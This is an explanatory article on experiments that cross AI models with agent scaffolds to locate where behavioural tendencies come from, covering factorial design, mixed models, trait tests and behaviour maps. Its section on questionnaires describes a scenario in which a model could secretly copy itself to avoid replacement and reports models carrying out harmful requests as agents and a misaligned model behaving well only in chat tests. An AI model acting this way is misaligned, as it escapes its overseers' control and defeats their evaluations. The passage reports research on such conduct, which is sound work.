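# Experiments that cross AI models with agent scaffolds to find where a behaviour comes from

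## Why can one comparison not show whether a behaviour comes from the model or the scaffold?

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching files, running commands or writing to a customer. It consists of a *model* and a *scaffold*. The model, also called a "backbone" or "base model", is the trained language model, a fixed set of numerical weights that takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, also called a "harness", "framework" or "decision architecture", is the software around the model. It builds the model's prompts, keeps its memory, structures its reasoning and planning, and executes its actions. A *component* is one separable part of a scaffold, such as a memory store or a self-review step. A *configuration* is one model paired with one scaffold, and a *run* is one attempt at a task by one configuration.

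Agents differ in how they behave as well as in how skilled they are. Some ask the user a clarifying question before changing anything, while others guess and continue. Some agree with whatever the user proposes, which researchers call sycophancy. A *behavioural tendency* is a way of acting that recurs across tasks and repeated runs. Researchers measure it as a rate or an average, such as the share of runs in which the agent asks at least one question.

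Anyone who wants to change a behaviour has to know where it comes from. If it comes from the model's weights, it will probably appear in other products that use the model, and the fix may be further training. If it comes from the scaffold, changing a few lines of code may remove it. It may also appear only when a particular model is combined with a particular scaffold, in which case testing either one in a different combination will miss it. The most readily available evidence is usually a comparison of two finished agents, which cannot distinguish between these cases.

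### One step of an agent

When a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the scaffold assembles a prompt from its general instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with text, which may include reasoning and a request to open a file. The scaffold finds that request in the text, opens the file and adds its contents to the record. It then builds the next prompt from the longer record, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches its step limit.

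The model receives information about the task only through prompts that the scaffold builds, and it acts only through replies that the scaffold can interpret. Every action in the agent's log therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, write this loop as a formula. They ran three models in two scaffolds on scientific tasks, from identifying unknown ions to operating an atomic force microscope, and found that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. Their starting point is the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives each possible next action its probability:

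$$\pi_{\text{agent}} = f(\pi_{\text{model}},\ \pi_{\text{scaffold}})$$

An action may be a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a final answer. Its probability at step $t$ depends on the state $s_t$, made up of the task prompt and the history up to that step. The model's part, $\pi_{\text{model}}$, determines how each word or word fragment is chosen. The scaffold's part, $\pi_{\text{scaffold}}$, covers prompting strategy, tool-call routing, memory management and the order of operations.

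Ríos-García and colleagues leave the form of $f$ general. If $f$ were a simple sum, the model and the scaffold would each contribute the same amount whatever the other was, and one could measure the two contributions separately and add them. But agents need not work this way. An instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" may have no effect on a model that already asks or one that ignores instructions, but a large effect on a model that follows instructions and doesn't already ask.

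The history in $s_t$ makes it harder to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because it contains the agent's own earlier actions. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, a position paper about benchmark scores, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that a small divergence at one decision can change the next tool call and its result, and so spread through the rest of the run. A difference in behaviour at step 30 may come from a difference in formatting at step 2.

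### Where scaffolds differ

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and compared their scaffolds on 12 dimensions. At least three of these plausibly affect how an agent tends to behave.

One difference between scaffolds is whether the user, the code or the model decides what happens next. In Aider, a command-line tool for programmers, the user picks the files and runs the searches, and the model has no tools to call. Agentless and AutoCodeRover, two systems for automatic bug repair, set the order of stages in code and call the model at fixed points. In nine of the 13 agents, the model chooses the next tool and decides where to look. In Prometheus, the model chooses tools within a stage, but the code controls the move from one stage to the next.

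Scaffolds also differ widely in the tools they offer, from none in Aider to 37 kinds of action in Moatless Tools. The counts exaggerate the difference in what the agents can do, since mini-swe-agent has a single tool, a command line, through which the model can read, search, edit and execute. AutoCodeRover has eight read-only tools in its search stage and none in its repair stage, so the model must write the patch from what the search has already collected. The number of times an agent goes back to look at more code while writing a patch would therefore be zero in AutoCodeRover with any model, which would look like decisiveness in the model even though the scaffold causes it.

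Scaffolds also differ in how they handle long runs, which produce more text than a model can take in. mini-swe-agent sends the whole history every time and crashes when it no longer fits. SWE-agent can keep the first and the most recent tool results and cut those in between. Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode have a model summarise the history once it passes a certain length, and Gemini CLI then runs an extra turn to check whether the summary has lost anything critical. Cline gives the model a tool for requesting a summary. If a scaffold has deleted the first two readings of a file from the prompt, an agent that opens the file a third time may look indecisive because of the scaffold.

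Some behaviour that an observer would credit to the main model comes from the scaffold or from a second model. After each edit, Aider can run the tests itself and, if they fail, prompt the model again with the error messages, which makes the agent look diligent. Codex CLI passes each tool call to a second model, the Guardian, which scores its risk from 0 to 100, and the scaffold blocks calls that score above 80. If an experimenter replaced the main model in Codex CLI but kept the Guardian, part of the agent's caution would remain. Ten of the 13 agents call more than one model, mostly to save money on routine work.

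Rombaut's taxonomy shows that scaffolds differ at points where behaviour could change, but he ran no experiments, so it does not show how much behaviour does change. The taxonomy covers only open-source coding agents. Rombaut was the only person who classified them, and he used AI coding assistants to help, but he tied each claim to a file and line that others can check.

Researchers differ on whether tools belong to the scaffold. Rombaut treats the tool set as part of it. Ríos-García and colleagues treat tools as part of the environment and give every configuration the same ones, so they can trace any remaining difference to the model or the scaffold. If two scaffolds come with different tools, the measured effect of the scaffold includes the effect of the tools. Either convention works if the experimenter states it and applies it consistently. Zhu and colleagues call this choice the candidate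 boundary, and list other influences that easily end up on the wrong side of it. For instance, a cloud provider's content filter may reject a request before it reaches the model, and in a careless log the rejection will look like a refusal by the model. Identical weights can also produce different text under different inference engines, the programs that run a model.

### Two agents, two differences

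Rombaut criticises an earlier study of coding agents' action logs that compared the OpenHands scaffold running the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Prometheus scaffold running the model DeepSeek-V3. OpenHands gives the model general search commands for finding its way around the code. Prometheus builds a graph of the code in advance and supplies tools for querying it. If one of these agents explores more before it edits, the cause may be the model, the scaffold or the two together. Statisticians call this a *confound*, because two possible causes change at the same time and the data cannot separate them. More runs of the same two agents would measure the gap more precisely but would not help identify its cause.

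Some invented numbers make the point exact. Model A in scaffold X asks a clarifying question in 20% of its runs, and model B in scaffold Y asks one in 70%. The gap is 50 percentage points. Everything now depends on two configurations that nobody has run, B in X and A in Y:

- If B in X asks in 70% of runs and A in Y in 20%, the model accounts for the whole gap.
- If B in X asks in 20% and A in Y in 70%, the scaffold accounts for the whole gap.
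- If both ask in 20%, neither change does anything alone, and the extra questions appear only when B meets Y.

All three cases fit the original comparison, so the only way to choose between them is to run the missing configurations. Suppose an experimenter runs them and gets the following results.

**Invented figures: share of runs in which the agent asks a clarifying question**

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Change from X to Y |
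| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Model B | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Change from A to B | +20 points | +40 points | |

When the model and scaffold are changed one at a time to get from A in X to B in Y, the share of the 50-point increase credited to each depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first raises the rate from 20% to 40%, and changing the scaffold then raises it to 70%. The model adds 20 points and the scaffold 30, so the scaffold looks like the bigger cause. Changing the scaffold first raises the rate from 20% to 30%, and changing the model then raises it to 70%, so the scaffold adds 10 points and the model 40. Both calculations are correct. They differ because changing the model adds 20 points in X but 40 in Y.

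### Simple effects, main effects and the interaction

In experimental design, a *factor* is something the experimenter varies, here the model and the scaffold. The *levels* of a factor are the versions tried, here A and B for the model and X and Y for the scaffold. A *cell* is one combination of levels together with all the runs made under it, so the table has four cells.

A *simple effect* is the effect of changing one factor while the other stays at one named level. In the table, the simple effect of the model is 20 points in X and 40 points in Y, and the simple effect of the scaffold is 10 points with A and 30 points with B. Comparing two models in one shared scaffold estimates only the simple effect of the model in that scaffold. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about task scores: when two models run under one harness and one scores higher, the evaluator may claim only that it did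 better under that harness. Similarly, an evaluator studying behaviour may claim only that B asks more questions than A when both run in X.

A *main effect* is the effect of changing one factor, averaged over the levels of the other. The model's main effect is the average of 20 and 40, which is 30 points. The scaffold's is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20 points.

The *interaction* is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. With two levels each, it is a difference of differences. The scaffold adds 30 points with B and 10 with A, so the interaction is 30 − 10 = 20 points. Starting from the model gives the same number: 40 points in Y less 20 points in X. In terms of the four cells it is

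$$(70 - 40) - (30 - 20) = 70 - 40 - 30 + 20 = 20.$$

If the interaction were zero, the scaffold would add the same number of points to both models, and the two routes through the table would give the same result.

These terms explain why the two routes give different answers. The 50-point gap consists of 20 points from changing the model in scaffold X, 10 from changing the scaffold with model A, and 20 from the interaction. The interaction is included in the effect of whichever factor changes second. Changing the scaffold second therefore accounts for 10 + 20 = 30 points, and changing the model second accounts for 20 + 20 = 40.

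The main effects also add up to the gap, 30 + 20 = 50, because averaging gives each factor half of the interaction: 20 + 10 for the model and 10 + 10 for the scaffold. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but no agent in the table has the average behaviour. Replacing A with B should add 20 points for someone who uses scaffold X and 40 for someone who uses Y.

### Changing one thing at a time

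Changing one thing at a time from a single baseline avoids the confound but misses any interaction between model and scaffold. A in X asks questions in 20% of its runs. Replacing only the model with B adds 20 points, and replacing only the scaffold with Y adds 10. If the effects were additive, B in Y would ask questions in 20 + 20 + 10 = 50% of its runs, but the actual figure is 70%. The extra 20 points are the interaction, which these tests miss because neither runs B in Y. That may well be the configuration that matters most, since a team that likes both changes will adopt both.

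*Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) describes the same problem in farming. One experimenter compares fertilisers on a single variety of a crop, while another compares varieties at a single level of fertiliser. After three years the variety trials produce a new winner, and nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to it. The fertiliser experimenter can object that the variety trials used a level of fertiliser he does not intend to recommend. The same argument applies when scaffolds are compared using one model and models are compared using one scaffold.

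The remedy is a *full factorial design*, an experiment that tests every combination of the factors' levels. Fisher recommended such experiments in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), against the prevailing maxim that one should ask Nature one question at a time. Yates developed methods for analysing them at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England and set these out for working experimenters in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (1937).

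Testing every combination of model and scaffold can take fewer runs than testing one factor at a time, because each run helps estimate the effects of both. Suppose an experimenter does 100 runs of each of the four combinations, 400 in all. To estimate the main effect of the model, they compare the 200 runs with model A against the 200 with model B, where each group is split equally between scaffolds X and Y. To estimate the main effect of the scaffold, they use the same 400 runs and compare the 200 in X against the 200 in Y. Getting 200 runs on each side of both comparisons from a single baseline would take 600 runs: 200 of A in X, 200 of B in X and 200 of A in Y. Even then, the experimenter could not estimate the interaction between model and scaffold.

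A crossed design saves the most runs when the interaction is small, because the main effects then describe every cell well. When the interaction is large, the experimenter needs the simple effects, each of which compares 100 runs with another 100. Yates put the standard error (the usual measure of chance error in an estimate) of a simple effect at about 1.4 times that of a main effect. He accepted the larger error because the alternative was a precise answer about the wrong variety.

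A factorial design also requires each model and each scaffold to stay the same in every combination, which is hard to ensure with agents. Aider, for example, has 13 formats in which a model can write its edits and chooses one based on the model's abilities, so two models running in Aider may get different instructions. An experimenter can make both models use one format, which may handicap a model that handles it badly, or let each use its own and count the choice of format as part of the scaffold. Zhu and colleagues accept either identical conditions or what they call semantically matched ones, which differ in detail but serve the same function.

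In Yates's example, a trial of nitrogen and potash on peas, the yields over six plots were 317.3 pounds with neither fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen alone, 307.5 with potash alone and 327.1 with both. On average, nitrogen raised the yield by 33.7 pounds and potash lowered it by 23.9. A farmer who compared only the untreated plots with the fully treated ones would have seen a gain of 9.8 pounds and concluded that neither fertiliser did much. Similarly, two agents can behave almost alike even though one has a model that asks more questions, because its scaffold suppresses them.

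The pea experiment also shows the limits of reading a table cell by cell. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it, a difference of differences of −28.2. (Yates halved this figure and reported an interaction of −14.1. Some statisticians still do this, so readers have to check which version a study uses.) An experimenter who had tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have called its effect trivial. But the plots also varied by chance, and Yates found the interaction too small relative to that variation to be statistically significant, while both main effects were significant. He advised using the average effects as the best estimates unless a series of experiments showed consistent interactions of this type.

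## How can a behavioural tendency be measured in the same way across scaffolds?

A crossed experiment measures a behaviour in every combination of model and scaffold, and the results are comparable only if they measure the same thing. The rate of clarifying questions, for example, is easy to define within one scaffold but harder to define across several. One scaffold may give the model a special tool for asking the user a question, while another treats any message without a tool call as the end of the run. An experimenter who counts calls to the question tool will find a large difference between these scaffolds even if the model is equally inclined to ask in both.

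The number also has to describe a tendency. An agent that asks a question in one run may have done so only because the task was vague. Psychologists treat a behaviour as a person's trait if it recurs from one occasion to the next, carries over from one situation to another, and differs between people. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same requirements to AI agents.

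### Turning recorded runs into features

Zhao and colleagues analysed 27,803 existing agent runs, selected from 345,667 that other researchers had published for 21 benchmarks. The analysed runs cover 80 models, 50 scaffolds and 12 kinds of task, from customer-service dialogue to software engineering. The largest cut, of 151,944 runs, came from a cap of 30 runs for each combination of model, task and scaffold. They also dropped about 43,000 runs with fewer than five events or steps, because these held too little behaviour to label. This rule limits what the data can show about caution, because it excludes runs in which an agent refuses at once or stops after two steps to ask for help.

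The researchers converted every run into one format, in which each step contains one model call (the model's reasoning, message and tool calls) and the results returned. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read each step, picked up to three short quotations and assigned each to one of ten groups of behaviour, such as planning, reasoning, executing or reflecting. From these labels the researchers computed 211 features of each run: how often each group occurs, which groups occur in the same step, which groups follow others, and when in the run they appear. Another 107 features came from LIWC-22, a program that measures the share of words in categories such as pronouns, negations and polite expressions. Before counting words, they removed code, file paths and terminal output.

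The labels are the weakest part of the method. As a check, one person labelled 56 steps from eight runs, and their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of the steps, while the person found it in 11. Random errors would make differences between models harder to see, but systematic errors could create false ones. If GPT-OSS-120B mistakes a certain phrasing for planning, models that favour that phrasing will consistently appear to plan more, so consistency tests will not reveal the error.

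### Removing the effects of task and scaffold

The 80 models did not all run on the same tasks or in the same scaffolds, so their raw averages are not comparable. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues fitted a *mixed model*, a regression that combines two kinds of effect:

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$, $\mu$ is a baseline, and $e_i$ is the remainder. The terms $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are *fixed effects*, one offset for each task and one for each scaffold. The term $\gamma$ is a *random intercept*, meaning that each language model has an offset that the method treats as a draw from a normal distribution. The researchers first dropped every scaffold that had run only one model, because such data cannot separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. They then subtracted the estimated task and scaffold offsets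 from every remaining run and added back the average of those offsets, which leaves the language model's part and the remainder.

The equation needs $\gamma$ because some scaffolds ran one model far more than others. Suppose model A plans in 60% of its steps and model B in 20%, whatever the scaffold. Scaffold X has 90 runs of A and 10 of B, and scaffold Y has 10 of A and 90 of B. The average is then 56% in X and 24% in Y. Without $\gamma$, this 32-point difference would be treated as an effect of the scaffold and subtracted from every run in X. A's adjusted average would then be about 14 points above B's, although the true difference is 40 points. With $\gamma$, the estimate of the scaffold's effect comes mainly from comparing A in X with A in Y, and B in X with B in Y. Neither comparison shows a difference, so the scaffold's estimated offset is close to zero.

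The equation gives each scaffold one offset and applies it to every model, which assumes that models and scaffolds do not interact. In the previous section's invented table of clarifying questions, scaffold Y added 10 points to model A's rate and 30 to model B's. Suppose A had run in both scaffolds but B only in Y. Almost all the evidence about the scaffolds would come from A, so Y's offset would be about 10 points, and B's 70% rate in Y would become about 60% on scaffold X's scale. If B had run only in X, its rate would have been 40%, so the estimate of B's tendency would depend on which scaffold it ran in.

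### Three tests of a tendency

Each adjusted feature then had to pass three tests. The first asks whether a model's average on a kind of task reflects its runs as a whole or a few odd ones. For every combination of model and task with at least five runs, the researchers split the runs at random into two halves and averaged each half. They then computed the correlation $r$ between the two sets of averages. Half the runs give a noisier average than all of them, so they applied the Spearman–Brown correction:

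$$\rho_{\text{stab}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

They averaged the result over ten random splits and kept features with $\rho_{\text{stab}} \geq 0.7$, a conventional minimum in psychological testing. A raw correlation of 0.54 between the halves is enough to meet this threshold.

The second test is whether models that show more of a behaviour on one kind of task also show more of it on others. The researchers put the averages in a table with a row for each model and a column for each kind of task, and correlated every pair of columns that shared at least four models. The mean of these correlations is $\rho_{\text{con}}$, which had to be at least 0.3 for a feature to pass. They chose this threshold because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed it.

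A feature can be stable and consistent and still hardly vary between models. The third test therefore uses the *intraclass correlation*, the fraction of the remaining variance that lies between models:

$$\text{ICC}(1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The threshold was 0.10. When a feature barely passes, 90% of the variance is still among runs of the same model, so the feature describes a model's average over many runs but is little help in predicting the next run. The fraction also excludes any variance that the adjustment removed as due to tasks and scaffolds.

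Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of these also passed the second, and 79 passed all three. The share of words such as "we" had the highest intraclass correlation, 0.49. Among features that describe actions, the highest was 0.36, for how much an agent's next kind of move tends to vary.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models carry traits that hold across tasks and scaffolds. They tested this directly for tasks, but for scaffolds they rely mostly on the additive equation. A direct test for scaffolds would repeat their second test with scaffolds as the columns. A low correlation would show that models rank differently from scaffold to scaffold.

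### Six factors

Many of the 79 features overlap, so the researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many measures. They found two dimensions in the action features and four in the language features.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
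| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader ("we", "please") | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking ("let me check", "Great") | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
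| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "never" and "all" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

The factors measure less than their names imply. The "responsible" factor is based on pronouns and politeness, so a model could score high on it while deleting the wrong files. The planful and deliberate factors are closer to behaviour, but they depend on the planning and reasoning labels, where agreement between the annotator and the human was poor.

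When the researchers removed each kind of task in turn and repeated the whole analysis, the two action factors reappeared almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor changed considerably without the software-engineering tasks, and no matching factor appeared without the dialogue tasks.

The published scores also list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its identifier and once without. The two entries are close on several factors, but on the absolutist factor one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66, a gap of three standard deviations. The researchers merged aliases of the same model where they recognised them, so they may have had a reason to keep these apart. If both entries refer to the same weights, the gap must come from something other than the model, such as differences in the tasks or scaffolds used for each set of runs.

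Zhao and colleagues also compared the factors with the models' own answers to a questionnaire on the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality. Self-reported extraversion correlated with the energetic factor at only r = 0.07 (p = 0.58). The largest correlation among the pairs they had matched in advance was 0.20, between agreeableness and the responsible factor, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In humans, such correlations are around 0.30. But with at most 80 models, the 95% margin of error around a correlation near zero is at least ±0.22, so 0.07 is barely distinguishable from the human figure. The matching is also loose, since saying "Great" after reading a file captures little of what extraversion means.

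### Can a questionnaire replace the runs?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that asking a model once how it would behave is not a sound substitute for testing it in each scaffold. They criticise a common kind of safety test that describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model what it would do, often with fixed answers to choose from. Treating the answers as evidence about agents assumes what they call *scaffold-generalization*, which means that a model's responses to such descriptions carry over to its behaviour in real situations when it runs in a scaffold.

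Their first of four reasons for doubt is that the inputs differ. In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells the model that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent in that position would receive a fire-safety policy, a list of files, chat messages about lunch and an email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement.

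The outputs differ as well. The model answers the questionnaire with a yes or a no, whereas the agent has to build a copy operation from ordinary commands, each of which may look harmless, and its prompt may not suggest copying at all. The agent also interacts continually, since it sees the result of each action and can adapt over many steps, while the questionnaire usually takes a single answer. Finally, a scaffold can change the model's internal processing by making it plan, reason at length or consult a memory store before it acts.

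Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open. Much of the evidence concerns skill. They cite a simple scaffold that raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, and another that raised the share of solutions above the human median on machine-learning tasks from 13.6% to 59.1%. But a scaffold that helps a model solve more puzzles may not change how honest the model is. They also cite the sensitivity of models to small changes in wording. Because scaffolds also word their prompts differently, this sensitivity is as good a reason to distrust a test in a single scaffold as it is to distrust a single questionnaire answer. Their evidence from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, mostly concerns hostile users.

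The more direct evidence compares the same model in chat and as an agent. Using AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests for agents, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse such requests in chat often carry them out inside a scaffold. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These results are strong evidence against treating a model's refusal rate in chat as its refusal rate as an agent. They don't settle whether questionnaires can rank models, because every model might comply more often as an agent while the most cautious in chat remained the most cautious in a scaffold. Testing that requires questionnaire answers and agent runs from the same large set of models. Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but their questionnaire asked about personality,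 not safety.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose validating any test of a behavioural tendency by applying it to models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour. If the test fails to catch these models across a range of scaffolds and situations, it does not measure that behaviour. In a crossed experiment, the same check would also show whether a behavioural score detects the behaviour equally well in every scaffold.

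### Scoring recorded actions instead of running agents

In live runs, small early differences become part of the history and affect later steps. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Agent Behavior Maps* by holding the history fixed. They take a set of recorded runs and, at each step, have each configuration's scaffold build its own prompt from the same task, observations and past actions. They then measure the probability that the model assigns to the next recorded action, so no configuration has to act.

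For configuration $i$, the score at step $t$ of recorded run $r$ is the logarithm of that probability, $\ell_{i,rt} = \log \pi_i(a_{rt} \mid h_{rt})$, where $a_{rt}$ is the recorded action and $h_{rt}$ the history before it. The researchers subtract the configuration's own mean score $\bar{\ell}_i$ and divide by the square root of the number of steps, $M$:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\left(\ell_{i,rt} - \bar{\ell}_i\right)_{r,t}$$

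The resulting list of numbers is the configuration's position on a map, and the distance $D_S$ between two positions measures how differently the configurations score the same actions. For example, in a recording of only two steps, suppose configuration P scores −0.5 and −2.5, Q scores −1.5 and −3.5, and R scores −2.5 and −0.5. Subtracting each configuration's mean gives +1 and −1 for both P and Q. They share a position because both score the first recorded action 2 higher than the second, although Q gives both actions a lower probability than P does. R becomes −1 and +1, at a distance of 2 from P and Q.

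What an experimenter would like to know is how different the configurations' own runs would be. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $K_{ij}$: the average, over runs that $i$ produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each run is under $i$ than under $j$. Fujikawa and colleagues prove that the map approximates it under certain conditions. With $\bar{T}$ as the mean length of the recorded runs,

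$$\left|K_{ij} - \tfrac{\bar{T}}{2}D_S^2\right| \le O\!\left(\varepsilon^3\,\mathbb{E}_i[T] + \lambda T_{\max}\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\mu^2}{\bar{T}}\right)$$

The bound is tight only if the two configurations give nearly the same probabilities at every step (small $\varepsilon$) and the recordings resemble the runs the configurations would produce (small $\lambda$). The term in $\lambda$ grows with the maximum run length $T_{\max}$, because small differences in the situations an agent reaches add up over a run. The last term comes from subtracting the means, where $\mu$ is the average difference in log-probability over a whole recorded run.

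Two different language models will often violate these conditions, so the researchers checked the approximation directly. They ran eight models on 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and had every model score every run, which gave a measured divergence for each of the 28 pairs. The map's estimates put the pairs in nearly the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95. An alternative version, which adds up the scores over each run before comparing configurations, reached 0.94. Both versions overestimated the divergence, with a median estimate 7.5 times the measured value for the map and 74 times for the alternative. Using 3,200 recorded runs instead of 100 left the 7.5-fold error unchanged, so it comes from the approximation rather than a shortage of data. Readers can therefore use the distances to judge which of two models is more like a third, but not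 how much more.

Fujikawa and colleagues ran a larger test of whether neighbours on the map act alike. They mapped 100 models using 500 recorded runs, then ran each model on other tasks and compared the sequences of actions. For each model, they measured, in standard deviations, how much closer its action sequences were to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of the remaining models. They did the same for five neighbours chosen by number of parameters, by model family, or by success rate.

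**Similarity of action sequences among a model's neighbours, by how the neighbours were chosen**

| Environment | Size | Family | Map | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| MiniWoB++ (web pages) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

In ALFWorld, where the recordings came from, the map showed behavioural similarity that success rates missed. The effect remained when only neighbours from other model families were allowed (0.60). In the other environments, the map did about as well as the success rate, although measuring the success rate requires running the agents. The similarity also faded by about the thirtieth neighbour, so there is little evidence for what distances between far-apart models mean. Each model attempted each task only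 once, and the researchers did not compare differences between models with the variation between repeated runs of one model.

Both of these tests used a single scaffold. Fujikawa and colleagues built 12 scaffolds from interchangeable components and scored them with 12 models on recorded customer-service conversations from τ-bench. The basic scaffold showed the model the last four steps and asked for an action. The additions were retrieval of relevant earlier steps, a summary of the history, a plan rewritten before each action, and free-form reasoning before each action. Adding a component moves a model to a new position on the map. If the effects are additive, adding two components should move the model by the sum of their separate movements.

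For most pairs of components, the predicted movement was close to the measured movement. Across 60 cases, the median cosine between the two was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, and the measured movement was a median of 0.98 times as long as predicted. The prediction was most accurate for retrieval with planning, with a cosine of 0.97. It was least accurate for planning with reasoning, where the cosine was 0.81 and the measured movement was only 0.74 times the predicted length. This is perhaps because both components make the model think before it acts, so they partly duplicate each other. With six models, the median cosine for pairs fell to 0.81 on software bugs (SWE-Bench) and 0.63 in ALFWorld.

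This additivity holds between components within one model, so we can infer little from it about the interaction between model and scaffold. A planning step could move model A one way and model B the opposite way, and the components' effects would still add up within each model. In the researchers' plot, the movements caused by a given component look roughly parallel across models, but they did not analyse this. They also compared predicted positions with measured positions on the map, not with behaviour in fresh runs.

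The method also requires the probability that a model assigns to an action it did not generate itself. Many commercial services do not return this, so all the models on the map have openly available weights. A distance also does not show which behaviour differs, so an experimenter who wants to know whether an agent asks more questions still has to count them.

### Rules for scoring runs from different scaffolds

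The behaviour should be defined without mentioning any scaffold's action format. For example, "the agent asked the user for information before it first changed a file" works whether the question arrives through a special tool or in an ordinary message. Fujikawa and colleagues similarly rewrite logged actions in a common form that preserves their effect on the environment. If a scaffold makes the behaviour impossible, as AutoCodeRover does with code searches during patch-writing, the scorer should record that instead of a rate of zero. It also helps to check what a signal means in each scaffold, since the same signal can have opposite meanings in two of them. In safety tests, even the answer format can change the result.

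A common file format does not by itself make measurements comparable across scaffolds. In the format that Zhao and colleagues used, a step is one call to the model. A scaffold that requests a plan in a separate call spreads the same work over more steps, so the share of steps with any other behaviour falls. Measuring rates per run or per task avoids this. The text available for scoring can also differ. If a provider withholds a model's reasoning, the scorer sees fewer statements of intent, and the model may appear to plan less than it does.

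The scorer, whether a human or a language model, should not know which configuration produced the run. A scorer who expects one model to be cautious may read caution into an ambiguous message. Zhao and colleagues do not report hiding this information from their annotator, GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the 80 models whose runs it labelled. To blind a scorer, an experimenter can remove model and scaffold names, cut the system prompt and put all runs in the same layout. Style may still reveal the configuration, so it helps to have scorers guess the source of each run and check whether they do better than chance. The experimenter should also check the scorer against human labels separately in each scaffold, because a scorer that misses more questions in one scaffold than in another will produce a false scaffold effect.

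## What is learned by keeping the model fixed and changing its reasoning, memory or planning?

The simplest way to test whether a scaffold causes a behaviour is to take one model, change something in the software around it and score the behaviour before and after. This measures the scaffold's effect on that model, and the effect may differ for another.

Some experimenters replace the whole scaffold, which measures the combined effect of its prompts, tools, memory and order of steps. Others switch a single component on or off and keep the rest fixed, which comes closer to identifying a cause that a developer can act on. Most published studies of either kind record task scores. The clearest experiments on social or moral tendencies are about cooperation and sycophancy, in which the model gives written answers instead of acting with tools. There is therefore little direct evidence about the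 dispositions of working agents.

### What has to stay the same

Keeping the model fixed requires the same weights in every run, but a model's public name does not guarantee that. Some providers let an undated name point to the newest version. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and file reading, and requested a dated version wherever the undated name could switch to a newer one. Google offered no dated version of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so that model could have changed during the experiment.

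The company that hosts a model can also affect its behaviour. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to a host. Requests for Kimi K2.5 could go to any of 14 hosts. Hosts may compress the weights to save memory or use different inference software, so if the mix of hosts changes between two scaffolds, any resulting change in behaviour will look like an effect of the scaffold. Tying a model to one host avoids this problem but makes the experiment depend on that host working. Two Llama 4 models that depended on a single host returned only errors, and the researchers had to replace them.

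Sampling settings also have to match, mainly temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The limits on steps and tokens have to match too, because an agent that runs out of either may look as if it gave up.

Many recent models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and a developer can switch this thinking mode on or off without changing the weights. An experiment on memory or planning should keep this setting the same throughout. Starace switched thinking off for every model, which makes the comparison fair, although the results may not carry over to the same models with thinking on. An experiment on reasoning should change the setting or the prompt, because replacing the model with a separately trained "reasoning model" also changes the weights.

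### Reasoning and cooperation

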